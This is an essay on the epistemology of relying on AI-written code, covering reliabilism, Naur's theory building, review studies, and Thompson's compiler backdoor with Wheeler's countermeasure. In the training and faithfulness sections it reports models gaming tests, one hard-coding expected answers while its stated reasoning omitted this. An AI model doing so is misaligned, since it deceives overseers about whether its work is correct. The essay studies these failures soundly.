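# Justified reliance on software written by AI models

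## What can justify relying on a program

People depend on software to pay wages and fly aircraft, but very few could check it themselves. Until recently, they could at least assume that a person had written it. Language models, AI systems that learn from huge bodies of text to produce more text, now write a large part of new software, and nobody can inspect a model to find out why it wrote a program the way it did. Whether people are justified in relying on such programs is a question for both software engineering, which has methods of testing and proof, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Relying on a program means acting on the expectation that it will work, which requires less than trusting whoever wrote it.

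A very small program already raises most of the problem. Suppose someone asks a language model for a Python function (a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result) to split a bill, counted in cents, among several people. The model returns this:

```python
def split(total, n):
    share, left = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (n - left)
```

The built-in `divmod` divides the total by the number of people and returns the whole-number share and the remainder. The function then adds each leftover cent to a different share, so ten dollars split among three people becomes 334, 333 and 333 cents. The person who asked wants to put `split` into an app that a few thousand households will use to settle their bills. What would justify doing that?

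### Correctness and origin

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a statement in words or logic of what the program must do. A specification for `split` might require that, given a total of zero or more whole cents and at least one person, it return one whole number per person, with the numbers adding up to the total and no two differing by more than one. `split` meets that specification. A lender might instead require all instalments to be equal except the last, which takes up the difference. Ten dollars in three instalments must then be 333, 333 and 334 cents, so the same three lines of Python would be incorrect.

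Specifications also leave out some of what people want, so a program can be correct without doing everything they want. For example, `split` always charges the extra cent to whoever is first in the list. The specification allows this, but the flatmate who pays the cent every month may object.

Whether a program is correct depends on its text and its specification, not on who wrote it. The same three lines return the same lists whether a careful engineer typed them, a model generated them or somebody copied them from a forum. Origin can still be evidence of correctness. If 990 of the thousand similar functions a source has produced were right, that is a reason to expect the next one to be right before anyone has looked at it. This evidence matters less as people examine the program itself, and someone who has a proof that `split` meets its specification learns almost nothing more about its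 correctness from finding out who wrote it.

In practice, people often judge a program by who or what wrote it. In the opinion piece *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, four software researchers (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) ask why programmers trust human-written code more than a model's when both have bugs. Part of their answer is that a human developer can take the blame and answer questions later, and that colleagues accept a change partly because of the developer's reputation. They concede that the developer may have left the organisation by the time anyone has a question.

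### How a model comes to write code

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, its developers run enormous amounts of text through it, including a lot of published source code, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting each fragment of text from the ones before it. Predicting code well requires learning the grammar of programming languages, the names of common operations and the usual ways of solving common problems. It also involves learning common mistakes, since the text contains those too, and nothing in this stage checks whether the code works.

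In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts programming tasks, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This has made models far better programmers. But the procedure rewards passing the tests, so it can reward an incorrect program if the tests don't cover the cases where the program fails. For example, a cruder version of the bill-splitter might have `return [round(total / n)] * n` as its only working line, which gives everyone the same rounded share. It correctly splits nine dollars among three people and ten dollars among four. But when it splits ten dollars among three, it returns 333 three times, which is a cent short. If the tests included only the first two cases, the training procedure would reward this version as much as the correct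 one.

Models now mostly write code as part of an agent, which Roychoudhury and colleagues describe as a wrapper around a model that lets it use tools and decide which to use next. An agent can write a function, test it, read the error messages and rewrite it, many times over. The program a person receives has usually passed some tests, and the agent may well have written them.

### The text and the process behind it

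`split` is short enough that anyone who knows Python can read it in a minute, and on a working computer with a working Python installation, its lines determine everything it will return. But the model produced `split` rather than the rounding version because of a long chain of arithmetic on billions of parameters, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of such a chain. The model will explain its choice if asked, but the explanation is more output from the same process, and it can be plausible even if the reasons it gives played no part in the choice.

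Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at that time. An element is relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether to believe the result.

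Under this definition, opacity is always relative to a person, and it can go away. How `split` works is opaque to someone who has never seen Python, until they learn a little of it. Programs written by people can be opaque too. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot in which hundreds of developers may have contributed to the components, and users have no way to find out how well each of them worked. A million-line program is opaque to each member of the team that maintains it, even though every line is readable. With AI-written code, people can also be ignorant of the process inside the model, and for now they can't remove that ignorance by studying the source code.

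So people can read the program even where they cannot read the model. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it matters more as the volume of AI-written code grows. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to the stock-market filing covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies build coding models, and most others are presumably behind them. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives a broader but older figure. It estimates that AI was already producing over 30% of new Python functions by programmers in the United States at the end of 2024. The estimate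 comes from a classifier trained to tell human-written functions from AI-written ones that did nearly the same job.

The best data on reading come from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). It examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had made to reasonably popular public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI systems were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. The counts imply that a human helped review about 16% of all the pull requests.

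In projects where the researchers had pull requests of both kinds, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low rate of human review doesn't seem to be specific to AI-written code. The record also shows only roughly who read the code. A developer who used the agent may have read every line without leaving a comment, and the researchers counted remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

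Some people deliberately accept code from a model without reading it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for building software by telling a model what to do and accepting whatever it produces. "I don't read the diffs anymore," Karpathy wrote, referring to the lists of changed lines. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the practice only for disposable programs with a small audience who accept the risk. It does not apply the term to programmers who let models write all their code but still review it.

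### Grounds for reliance

Several different kinds of reason can justify relying on `split`. One is that its author understands it. An author who knows why the leftover cents are handed out one at a time can tell the app's owner which changes are safe, such as starting with a different flatmate each month, and which would make money disappear. This understanding doesn't help if the author is dishonest, because someone who knows exactly how the rounding works is well placed to divert the odd cent to a private account. The author's honesty is therefore a separate reason. When the author is a model, judging its honesty means asking what its training has disposed it to do and whether anyone has tampered with it.

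Other reasons come from running the program. A computer can try `split` on every total from one cent to a hundred dollars, for every group of one to a hundred people, in seconds. The results are conclusive for those million cases, but they are only evidence, though in this instance very good evidence, about a bill of two hundred dollars. Several programmers or several models can also write the function separately, and their versions' answers can be compared. Agreement is reassuring to the extent that they would not all have made the same mistake, and models that learned from much the same text might all make it.

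Proof covers every case at once. Division with remainder guarantees that the total equals *n* × *share* + *left*, with *left* at least zero and smaller than *n*. The list that `split` returns has *left* entries of *share* + 1 and *n* − *left* entries of *share*, so its sum is

*left* × (*share* + 1) + (*n* − *left*) × *share* = *n* × *share* + *left*,

which is the total. It has *n* entries, and no two differ by more than one. That is the whole specification, for bills of any size. What remains is to assume that Python does its arithmetic properly and that the specification was the right one to begin with. Programs of realistic size need proofs far too long to write out like this, which is why their authors have computers check them.

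The model's record can also provide some justification for relying on `split`. If the model has written many similar functions and somebody has counted the faulty ones, the count is evidence of how likely `split` is to be correct, even before anyone has read it, run it or proved anything about it. The evidence is stronger if the earlier tasks were closely similar and the count was careful.

### Warrant, and who has to have it

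Warrant is whatever makes a person justified in believing that a program will do what it should. A true belief can lack warrant. For example, someone who picks `split` from five candidate functions because it is the shortest has no warrant for believing that it is correct, even though it is.

Philosophers disagree about whether people must have access to the reasons that justify their beliefs. Internalists hold that they must, while externalists hold that they need not. Suppose a bookkeeper accepts the figures from an accounting package that uses `split`. The function has been proved correct and has never failed, but the bookkeeper doesn't know either fact. An externalist can call the bookkeeper's belief in the figures justified, because the facts that make the function dependable hold whether or not the bookkeeper knows them. An internalist requires a reason that the bookkeeper has. Years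 of accounts that balanced could be such a reason, but the proof could not, because the bookkeeper doesn't know about it.

The best-known form of externalism is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. In Schmidt and Blatt's formulation, a belief is justified if and only if it results from a process that is in fact sufficiently likely to produce true beliefs in the relevant context. (Computational reliabilism, a recent adaptation, applies this idea to the results of computer systems.) The process ends in a person's belief, so it includes what that person does with the program as well as what the model did.

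Suppose, for example, that a model writes correct functions 80% of the time. A programmer who accepts every function as correct will be right 80% of the time. A colleague uses the same model but first runs tests that catch nine out of ten faulty functions and never reject a good one. Out of every 100 functions the model writes, the colleague accepts the 80 good ones and 2 bad ones, and so is right about 98% of the time. Even if both accept the same copy of `split`, a reliabilist will say that the colleague's belief in it is better warranted.

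Internalists and reliabilists disagree most sharply when a check fails unnoticed. If the colleague's testing tool breaks one night and from then on reports success for every program, the colleague might see fifty passed tests the next morning and believe that a new function works. Internalists would consider this belief as well justified as one formed the day before, since the colleague's reasons look exactly the same. Reliabilists would say that the testing no longer helps justify the belief, because the tool would have reported success even if the function didn't work.

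Anthropic's own practice is an example of relying on a process. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming agent, now leaves most of the code reading to machines. AI reviewers look for bugs in every pull request, and an automatic classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Osmani and colleagues report that between June and September 2026 the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

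A reliabilist would count that decline as the right sort of evidence, although a team only undoes the mistakes it notices. An internalist need not object either, because the engineers can cite the figures on how often changes go wrong as a reason for their reliance. That reason concerns the process, though, and doesn't explain why any particular line is there. A customer who installs Claude Code has typically seen neither the figures nor the code.

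## Naur's compiler: what an author's understanding is evidence for

The Claude Code team says that no one on it holds a complete mental model of the program. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that such a model is the main thing programmers produce, and that the code is secondary. His chief evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

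Naur describes a group of programmers, group A, who had written a compiler that worked very well. A second group, B, needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, to run on a different computer. B decided to build on A's compiler and signed a contract with A for support. B got the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A.

B's programmers worked out how to add the new language features and sent their proposals to A for review. In several major cases, A's members saw at once that B had ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length, and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members suggested simple alternatives that fit within the existing structure, and B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation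 later took over the compiler without A's advice. About ten years on, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of later additions had made it useless.

This is an anecdote, with no comparison group or measurements, and it includes no case of the compiler translating a program wrongly. Naur accepts that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, meaning that the program then behaves as they wanted, and that some of these ways still wreck the design. So A's understanding was mainly evidence of how the compiler would hold up under further changes. It's less clear that it was evidence of whether the compiler was correct when B received it.

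Naur's other case, a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production, has more to do with faults. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any extra documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they kept running into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

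### The theory in the programmer's head

Naur calls this kind of knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify what they do and answer questions about it. Someone who makes good jokes is behaving intelligently, but has a theory of joking only if they can also discuss why the jokes work.

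An author who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of it corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. The author can also give reasons why each part is the way it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, the author can modify it well, because the author sees which existing features the new demand resembles.

Naur thought that nobody could write all this down, because so much of it consists in recognising similarities. To understand mechanics, someone has to know Newton's laws and also see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet. Naur held that no list of criteria captures that kind of similarity, just as none captures the resemblance between two faces. B's programmers had the description of the compiler's facilities but did not see that they could use them for their new features.

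Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He held that new programmers can learn the theory only by working closely with people who already have it. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

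The argument seems too weak to support that last step. It shows only that readers of a text must do the recognising themselves. But students learn to see planets as falling bodies, and they learn much of this from textbooks and exercises.

### What an argument adds to a list of tests

A short function shows what an author's understanding can support. A post office sorts parcels into bands with upper limits of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 grams, and this function finds the right band for a parcel:

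```python
def band(limits, weight):
    lo, hi = 0, len(limits)
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if limits[mid] < weight:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid
    return lo
```

The function returns 2 for a 300-gram parcel, which means the 500-gram band because Python counts positions from zero. For a parcel too heavy for every band, it returns 4, one position past the end of the table. It checks a limit near the middle of the table, discards the part that can't contain the answer, and repeats with what remains.

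Suppose the programmer had typed `hi = mid - 1` instead of `hi = mid`. With the post office's table, the faulty version gives the right answer for parcels of 50, 100, 200, 250, 600, 1,000 and 1,200 grams, but it puts every parcel over 250 grams, up to and including 500, in the 250-gram band. Someone who tested a parcel from every band would catch this, but the fault affects different weights in different tables, and passing the seven tests doesn't show which ones.

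The author of the correct version can give an argument that covers them all. At every stage, each limit before position `lo` is too small for the parcel, and each limit from position `hi` onwards is big enough. This is true at the start because neither region contains any limits. The table is in ascending order, so if the limit at `mid` is too small, all the earlier ones are too, and `lo` can move to `mid + 1`. Otherwise, the limit at `mid` and all the later ones are big enough, and `hi` can move to `mid`. Each step narrows the gap between `lo` and `hi`, and when it closes, `lo` is the position of the first limit that is big enough, or the end of the table if there is none. The argument fails for the faulty version at the step that moves `hi`, because the function may never have compared the limit at the new position with the parcel's weight.

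So the argument justifies conclusions about inputs nobody has tried. It also supports predictions about changed conditions, because it shows what the function depends on. Suppose the post office introduces a 750-gram band and a clerk adds it at the end of the table, after 1,000. The author can tell straight away that this will cause trouble, because the table is no longer in ascending order. The function now rejects a 900-gram parcel as too heavy and charges a 600-gram parcel at the 1,000-gram rate. All the old tests still pass, since they use the old table.

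The author is also better placed to repair the damage. When a customer complains about the rejected parcel, the author would sort the table. A programmer who lacks the argument might instead add a special rule for parcels between 750 and 1,000 grams, which would settle the complaint but leave the post office overcharging for parcels between 500 and 750 grams.

### How far the author's word goes

Anyone can check the argument for `band` in a few minutes, after which they no longer need the author. Most real programs come without such an argument. The reasons for their design are mostly in people's heads, incomplete and partly wrong, and everyone else has to take the author's word for them.

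Authors are often wrong about code they have just written. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write a short Java program without AI. Later in the same session, the experimenter planted four faults in each program, and participants found 88.5% of them on average. Before the search, 24 of the 33 participants with usable interviews had rated their understanding of their own code five out of five, and the other nine had rated it four. For about 59% of the faults they found, participants said they had remembered the original text, which is different from knowing why it was right.

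Even a sound argument can rest on an assumption that the author never noticed. The argument for `band` holds only if the computer adds `lo` and `hi` exactly. Python does, but many languages store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, so the sum can overflow if the table is enormous.

Authors also forget and change jobs, as the later history of B's compiler illustrates. Most users could never have questioned them anyway, and have to judge their understanding mostly by how the software has performed. If people who buy accounting software believe that its programmers understand it, that's largely because the product has worked and the company has fixed its faults. The programmers' understanding still helps users, because it makes the program more likely to have been faultless to begin with and means that somebody can probably fix it when it fails.

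### Human errors and machine errors

When an AI writes code, there may be no person who ever had the theory. Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that this changes which faults people should expect. Human programmers misread requirements, forget things, get tired and cut corners to meet deadlines, and a few plant faults deliberately. A model's faults come from patterns in its training data, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and randomness in its output. Suppose a script for preparing the training data had replaced `cout`, the usual output command in C++, with Python's `print`. The model would then keep writing the wrong command in C++, however simple the task.

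Chacón Sartori concludes that testers should look for the faults that each source of code tends to produce. For models, these include insecure patterns copied from public code, and functions that are fine on their own but don't fit the rest of the project. Tests are then an "epistemic warrant" for code from an opaque source. They let people measure how often the code fails, though they can't establish that it has no errors.

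Chacón Sartori wrote that models can't recognise their own failures, and offered a very hard scheduling problem that the best models of the time got badly wrong. This part has dated, because agents now find and fix many of their own mistakes by running the code. The point about causes still holds. When a person has solved the hard part of a problem, colleagues reasonably assume that the easy part is fine too, because they know from long experience which human abilities go together. They can't simply assume the same of a model, and need evidence about which of its abilities go together.

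### Debts of understanding

In 2026, several authors described the missing theory as a debt, by analogy with "technical debt", the programmers' term for the extra work that messy code causes later. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) uses its title phrase for the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. Maintainers new to a system may let a model make the changes and never form a theory. Experienced maintainers have a theory, but it goes out of date as generated changes accumulate.

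Ginac illustrates the second problem with an invented example. An engineer built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, including a check that compares identifying keys to stop the same payment from going through twice. Over six months she reviews and approves a series of AI-generated changes, all of which pass their tests. Then customers complain of duplicate charges. She examines her check first and finds that it works. One of the changes moved where the service creates the key, so every retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment. Her theory still accurately describes the system she built, but she looks in the wrong place because she relies on it.

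Naur recommended consulting the original authors or writing the program again, but neither helps much with generated code. Nobody derived the code, so there is no human author to consult, and although a model can easily rewrite it, no person learns the theory from that. Ginac predicts that companies that rely heavily on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures than otherwise similar companies, but will notice failures just as quickly and have no more defects. This is a good prediction to test because it separates the value of understanding from the value of passing tests. Ginac has proposed a study but not run it.

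*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies the closely related idea of "cognitive debt" to teams. In a course Storey taught, a team of students had been building a product quickly, and by the eighth week simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

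*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. On this definition, a team can safely be ignorant of a lot. The researchers reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found repeated complaints that working code and passing tests hide the gap until somebody has to change or explain something. One practitioner described ten-minute fixes turning into four-hour investigations. But the researchers searched for discussions of the problem, so their review can't show how common it is.

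### What the experiments measured

In the best-known experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two things with Trio: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. A random half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

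The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). It was largest on the debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

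Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
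| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small. The participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may already have been more eager to learn.

The quiz tested knowledge of a library. Oertel and colleagues came closer to testing what Naur meant, which was understanding of a particular program. Their participants wrote one program alone and another with help from a chat model, and for a third task they only read the description. They then looked for planted faults in the assisted program and in an unseen solution to the third task. They found 80% of the faults in the assisted code and 66.9% in the unseen code. Estimated search times per fault were 32.5 seconds for self-written code,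 41.6 for assisted code and 87.2 for unseen code. So participants understood the code they wrote with the model nearly as well as code they wrote alone, and much better than code they had never seen. But the tasks were small and the model was fairly weak, which probably kept the participants involved.

Coding agents leave people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game resembling noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced better websites faster, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent, which directly tested Naur's criterion of being able to modify a program. The agent users did slightly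 better, but they had started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for its quality.

### Whether anyone can hold the theory of AI-written code

Ginac doubts that reading the code afterwards is enough for someone who wasn't involved in writing it, because reviewing a change is not the same as deriving it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that reviewers can't easily tell whether they have understood. Programmers who misunderstand a system usually find out when they try to change it by hand and fail. A reviewer who approves a generated change that has passed its tests gets no such warning. Spinellis also argues that models write plausible-looking code even when it's wrong, which makes faults harder to spot. These claims are inferences from general psychology and from how models work, and the paper reports no measurements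 of code reviewers.

However, the two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who generated code first and then asked questions about it scored highest. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes keeping a theory of a system while agents write most of the code. Goedecke rejects about 80% of what the agents produce after a quick look, because it doesn't fit that theory, and ends up using about 10%. This theory is less detailed than if Goedecke had written every line, but programmers' theories have always left out some details, such as how the operating system works. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review enforce this kind of engagement by refusing to merge code until a developer can explain it.

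It seems, then, that people can gain a theory of a program by reading it if they put in the effort and check their understanding, though the experiments suggest that many don't. Reading would also be easier if programs included more of the reasons behind them. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a programming language based on the view, contrary to Naur's, that well-written prose can convey the theory of a program.

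Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, goes further and treats code as knowledge that needs no knower. One example is a simplified program for calculating radiotherapy doses. Its comments give the origin of each constant, and a test repeats the measurement behind one of them, so the test will fail if the treatment machine drifts. The file therefore contains some of the justifications that Naur thought only programmers could supply. But the formula is a simplification, with one constant in place of the detailed tables that real planning systems use. Monperrus has to explain this outside the code, so someone who had only the code might not realise it.

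Writers disagree about whether the model itself can hold the theory. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for systems that produce working code without knowing why it works. Goedecke thinks that agents do build theories, because in their logs they form, test and revise hypotheses about a program, and because it seems implausible that anything could debug a million-line program without a theory. Goedecke allows that they might instead be matching the program to similar ones in their training data. An agent normally loses any theory it has built when the session ends and has to build a new one next time, so it is always in the position of Naur's newcomers.

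Naur wrote that the theory is inextricably bound to human beings, because nobody can reduce the recognition of similarities to explicit rules. This argument doesn't obviously apply to language models, since a trained model doesn't work by following rules that somebody wrote down. On Ryle's definition, a model has the theory if it can do what a person with the theory can do. Models can modify programs, but whether they can explain and justify them depends partly on how far people can rely on the reasons the models give.

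### Whether a model's stated reasons are its reasons

Many models produce written reasoning before they write code. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. They can't observe that process directly, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

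One of the simpler tests is to compare a model's reasoning with its code. *Decalage* (2026) compared the two for security checks in about 4,000 functions by small models, roughly half of them written under a prompt that asked for secure code. Under that prompt, a check appeared in 49.9% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one and in 16.7% of the others. So the reasoning was informative, but a reader who assumed that a mentioned check was in the code would have been wrong about half the time. The researchers detected checks by searching for typical wording, so they may have miscounted some.

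*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a worse kind of mismatch. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, on programming tasks and rewarded it for passing visible tests. It often learned to write a lookup table of the expected answers, which failed on hidden tests. After ordinary training, its reasoning often consisted of generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. With some alternative training methods, the table appeared in the reasoning more often, but the model didn't necessarily stop using it.

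Both experiments used models far weaker than the ones that now write most AI-generated code, so their figures may not carry over. Unfaithful reasoning also matters less when a model's explanation is an argument about the code than when it is a claim about what the model considered. If a model supplies the argument about `lo` and `hi` for the function `band`, a reader can check it line by line, and it is sound whether or not it played any part in how the model wrote the function. But suppose the model adds that it considered whether a table might be in the wrong order, and ruled this out because another part of the program always sorts the tables. A reader can look for the sorting, but can't tell from the code whether the model ever considered the problem, or what else it overlooked.

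## Thompson's altered compiler: trusting code and trusting whoever wrote it

A reader can check the argument for `band` line by line, but the computer runs an executable, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. (Python programs depend on a compiler too, because somebody had to compile the program that runs them.) In the prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added something harmful to another program, although no source code, including the compiler's own, contained any trace of it.

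### A change that no source code shows

The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the source code of the next. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler's source code says, in effect, that `\n` means `\n`. This works because the existing compiler executable already contains the character's number. To add `\v` for the vertical tab, a programmer first has to put its number, 11, in the source code. After compiling that version and switching to it, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is then no longer in the source code, but each new version of the compiler gets it from the previous one.

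Thompson's harmful change spread the same way. Whenever the altered compiler compiled Unix's login program, it made the compiled program accept a secret password as well as the user's real one. Whenever it compiled the C compiler, it put both alterations into the new version. Once Thompson had an executable that did this, he could remove the alterations from the source code. Someone could then read every line of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still have a login program that let Thompson in.

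According to Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the security researchers Paul Karger and Roger Schell had pointed out the possibility ten years earlier. Thompson also tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs. The dissertation reports that nobody detected it, but Wheeler's web page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* corrects this. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time someone recompiled it, and people who noticed the growth experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke. Thompson wasn't sure that they ever realised what they had found. Others have since altered programming tools with worse intentions. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one security firm's estimate.

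Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out trusting nearly all software, especially since Thompson added that similar tampering could be hidden in the instructions built into a processor. The summary printed above the lecture is milder, saying that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. But even that wouldn't be enough in Thompson's scenario, because programmers who took over the altered compiler in good faith would pass the change on with every version they released. A user would have to trust everyone who had ever worked on the compiler or on the earlier compilers used to build it.

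### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson is a test called diverse double-compiling, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. Write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the executable that compiler *X* produces from source code *s*. Suppose that *A* is the suspect compiler and *s* is supposedly its source code. In the simplest case, *A*'s makers say that they produced it by having the compiler compile itself. The tester takes a second compiler, *T*, compiles *s* with it, and then uses the result to compile *s* again. This gives

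*c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*)),

which the tester compares with *A*, bit by bit.

The first result, *c*(*s*, *T*), will contain different machine instructions from *A*, because *T* translates C in its own way. But if *T* compiles *s* correctly, the result will behave as *s* specifies, and so will *A* if nobody has tampered with it. Programs that behave identically produce the same output from the same input, so the executables these two make from *s* should match exactly. If *A* contains a change like Thompson's, it has instructions that *s* doesn't call for. The version that started from *T* lacks them, so the comparison fails.

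Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable does what its source code says. The tester must have good reason to believe that nothing hidden in *T*, or in the computers and tools used for the test, would affect this result. *T* must also be able to compile *s* and must interpret the language as *s* requires. The compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. *T* can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code that targets other programs. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which the test exposed.

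A compiler that passes may still do things its users wouldn't want, because the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code. In Wheeler's example, programmers discovered in 2016 that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry (code that reports on a program's use) to whatever they compiled. Somebody still has to read the source code to find unwanted behavior like this.

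The strength of the test also depends on how different the second compiler is. The makers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a safe starting point for building everything else, got identical results on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three set-ups shared so many components. The makers later repeated the test with an unrelated compiler, tcc.

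Thompson was right that reading source code can't by itself show what a program does, but that doesn't mean people have to trust whoever wrote it. To beat Wheeler's test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance, and the tester can choose the second one years after the attack. The two compilers might share an honest mistake, but they are very unlikely to both acquire a self-copying change by accident. Wheeler thinks it's pointless to complain that people trust others, since everyone has to. In his view, the real problem was that nobody had a practical way to check.

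### What an author's honesty adds

When nobody can check everything, it still matters whether the author is honest. Suppose a login program has an ordinary bug that makes it give the wrong answer for 1% of passwords. A tester who tries a thousand random passwords will miss the bug only about four times in 100,000. Now suppose the program's only flaw is that it also accepts one secret password of eight letters and digits. There are about 218 trillion such passwords, so a million random attempts have about a one in 218 million chance of finding it. The program's failure rate in ordinary use will be practically zero until somebody who knows the password uses it.

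Someone who plants a fault, unlike someone who makes one by accident, can choose to put it where testers are unlikely to look. Evidence that an author is honest is therefore partly evidence that untested cases resemble the tested ones. A good record of past programs can't fully replace evidence of honesty, because a dishonest author may write a hundred sound programs before planting a fault in one.

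Most philosophers would say that judging an author to be honest isn't necessarily trusting the author. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986, and Nguyen illustrates the difference in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. A lecturer notices that a colleague walks past the office at five to twelve every day and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could reasonably feel betrayed. For Baier, the possibility of betrayal is the sign of trust, and people can rely on objects but not trust them.

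Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. This factor can give people a further reason to rely on software. A maintainer who has promised to deal with security problems, and who cares that hospitals depend on the program, will probably respond well to a new kind of problem. Past performance is weaker evidence of how they will respond.

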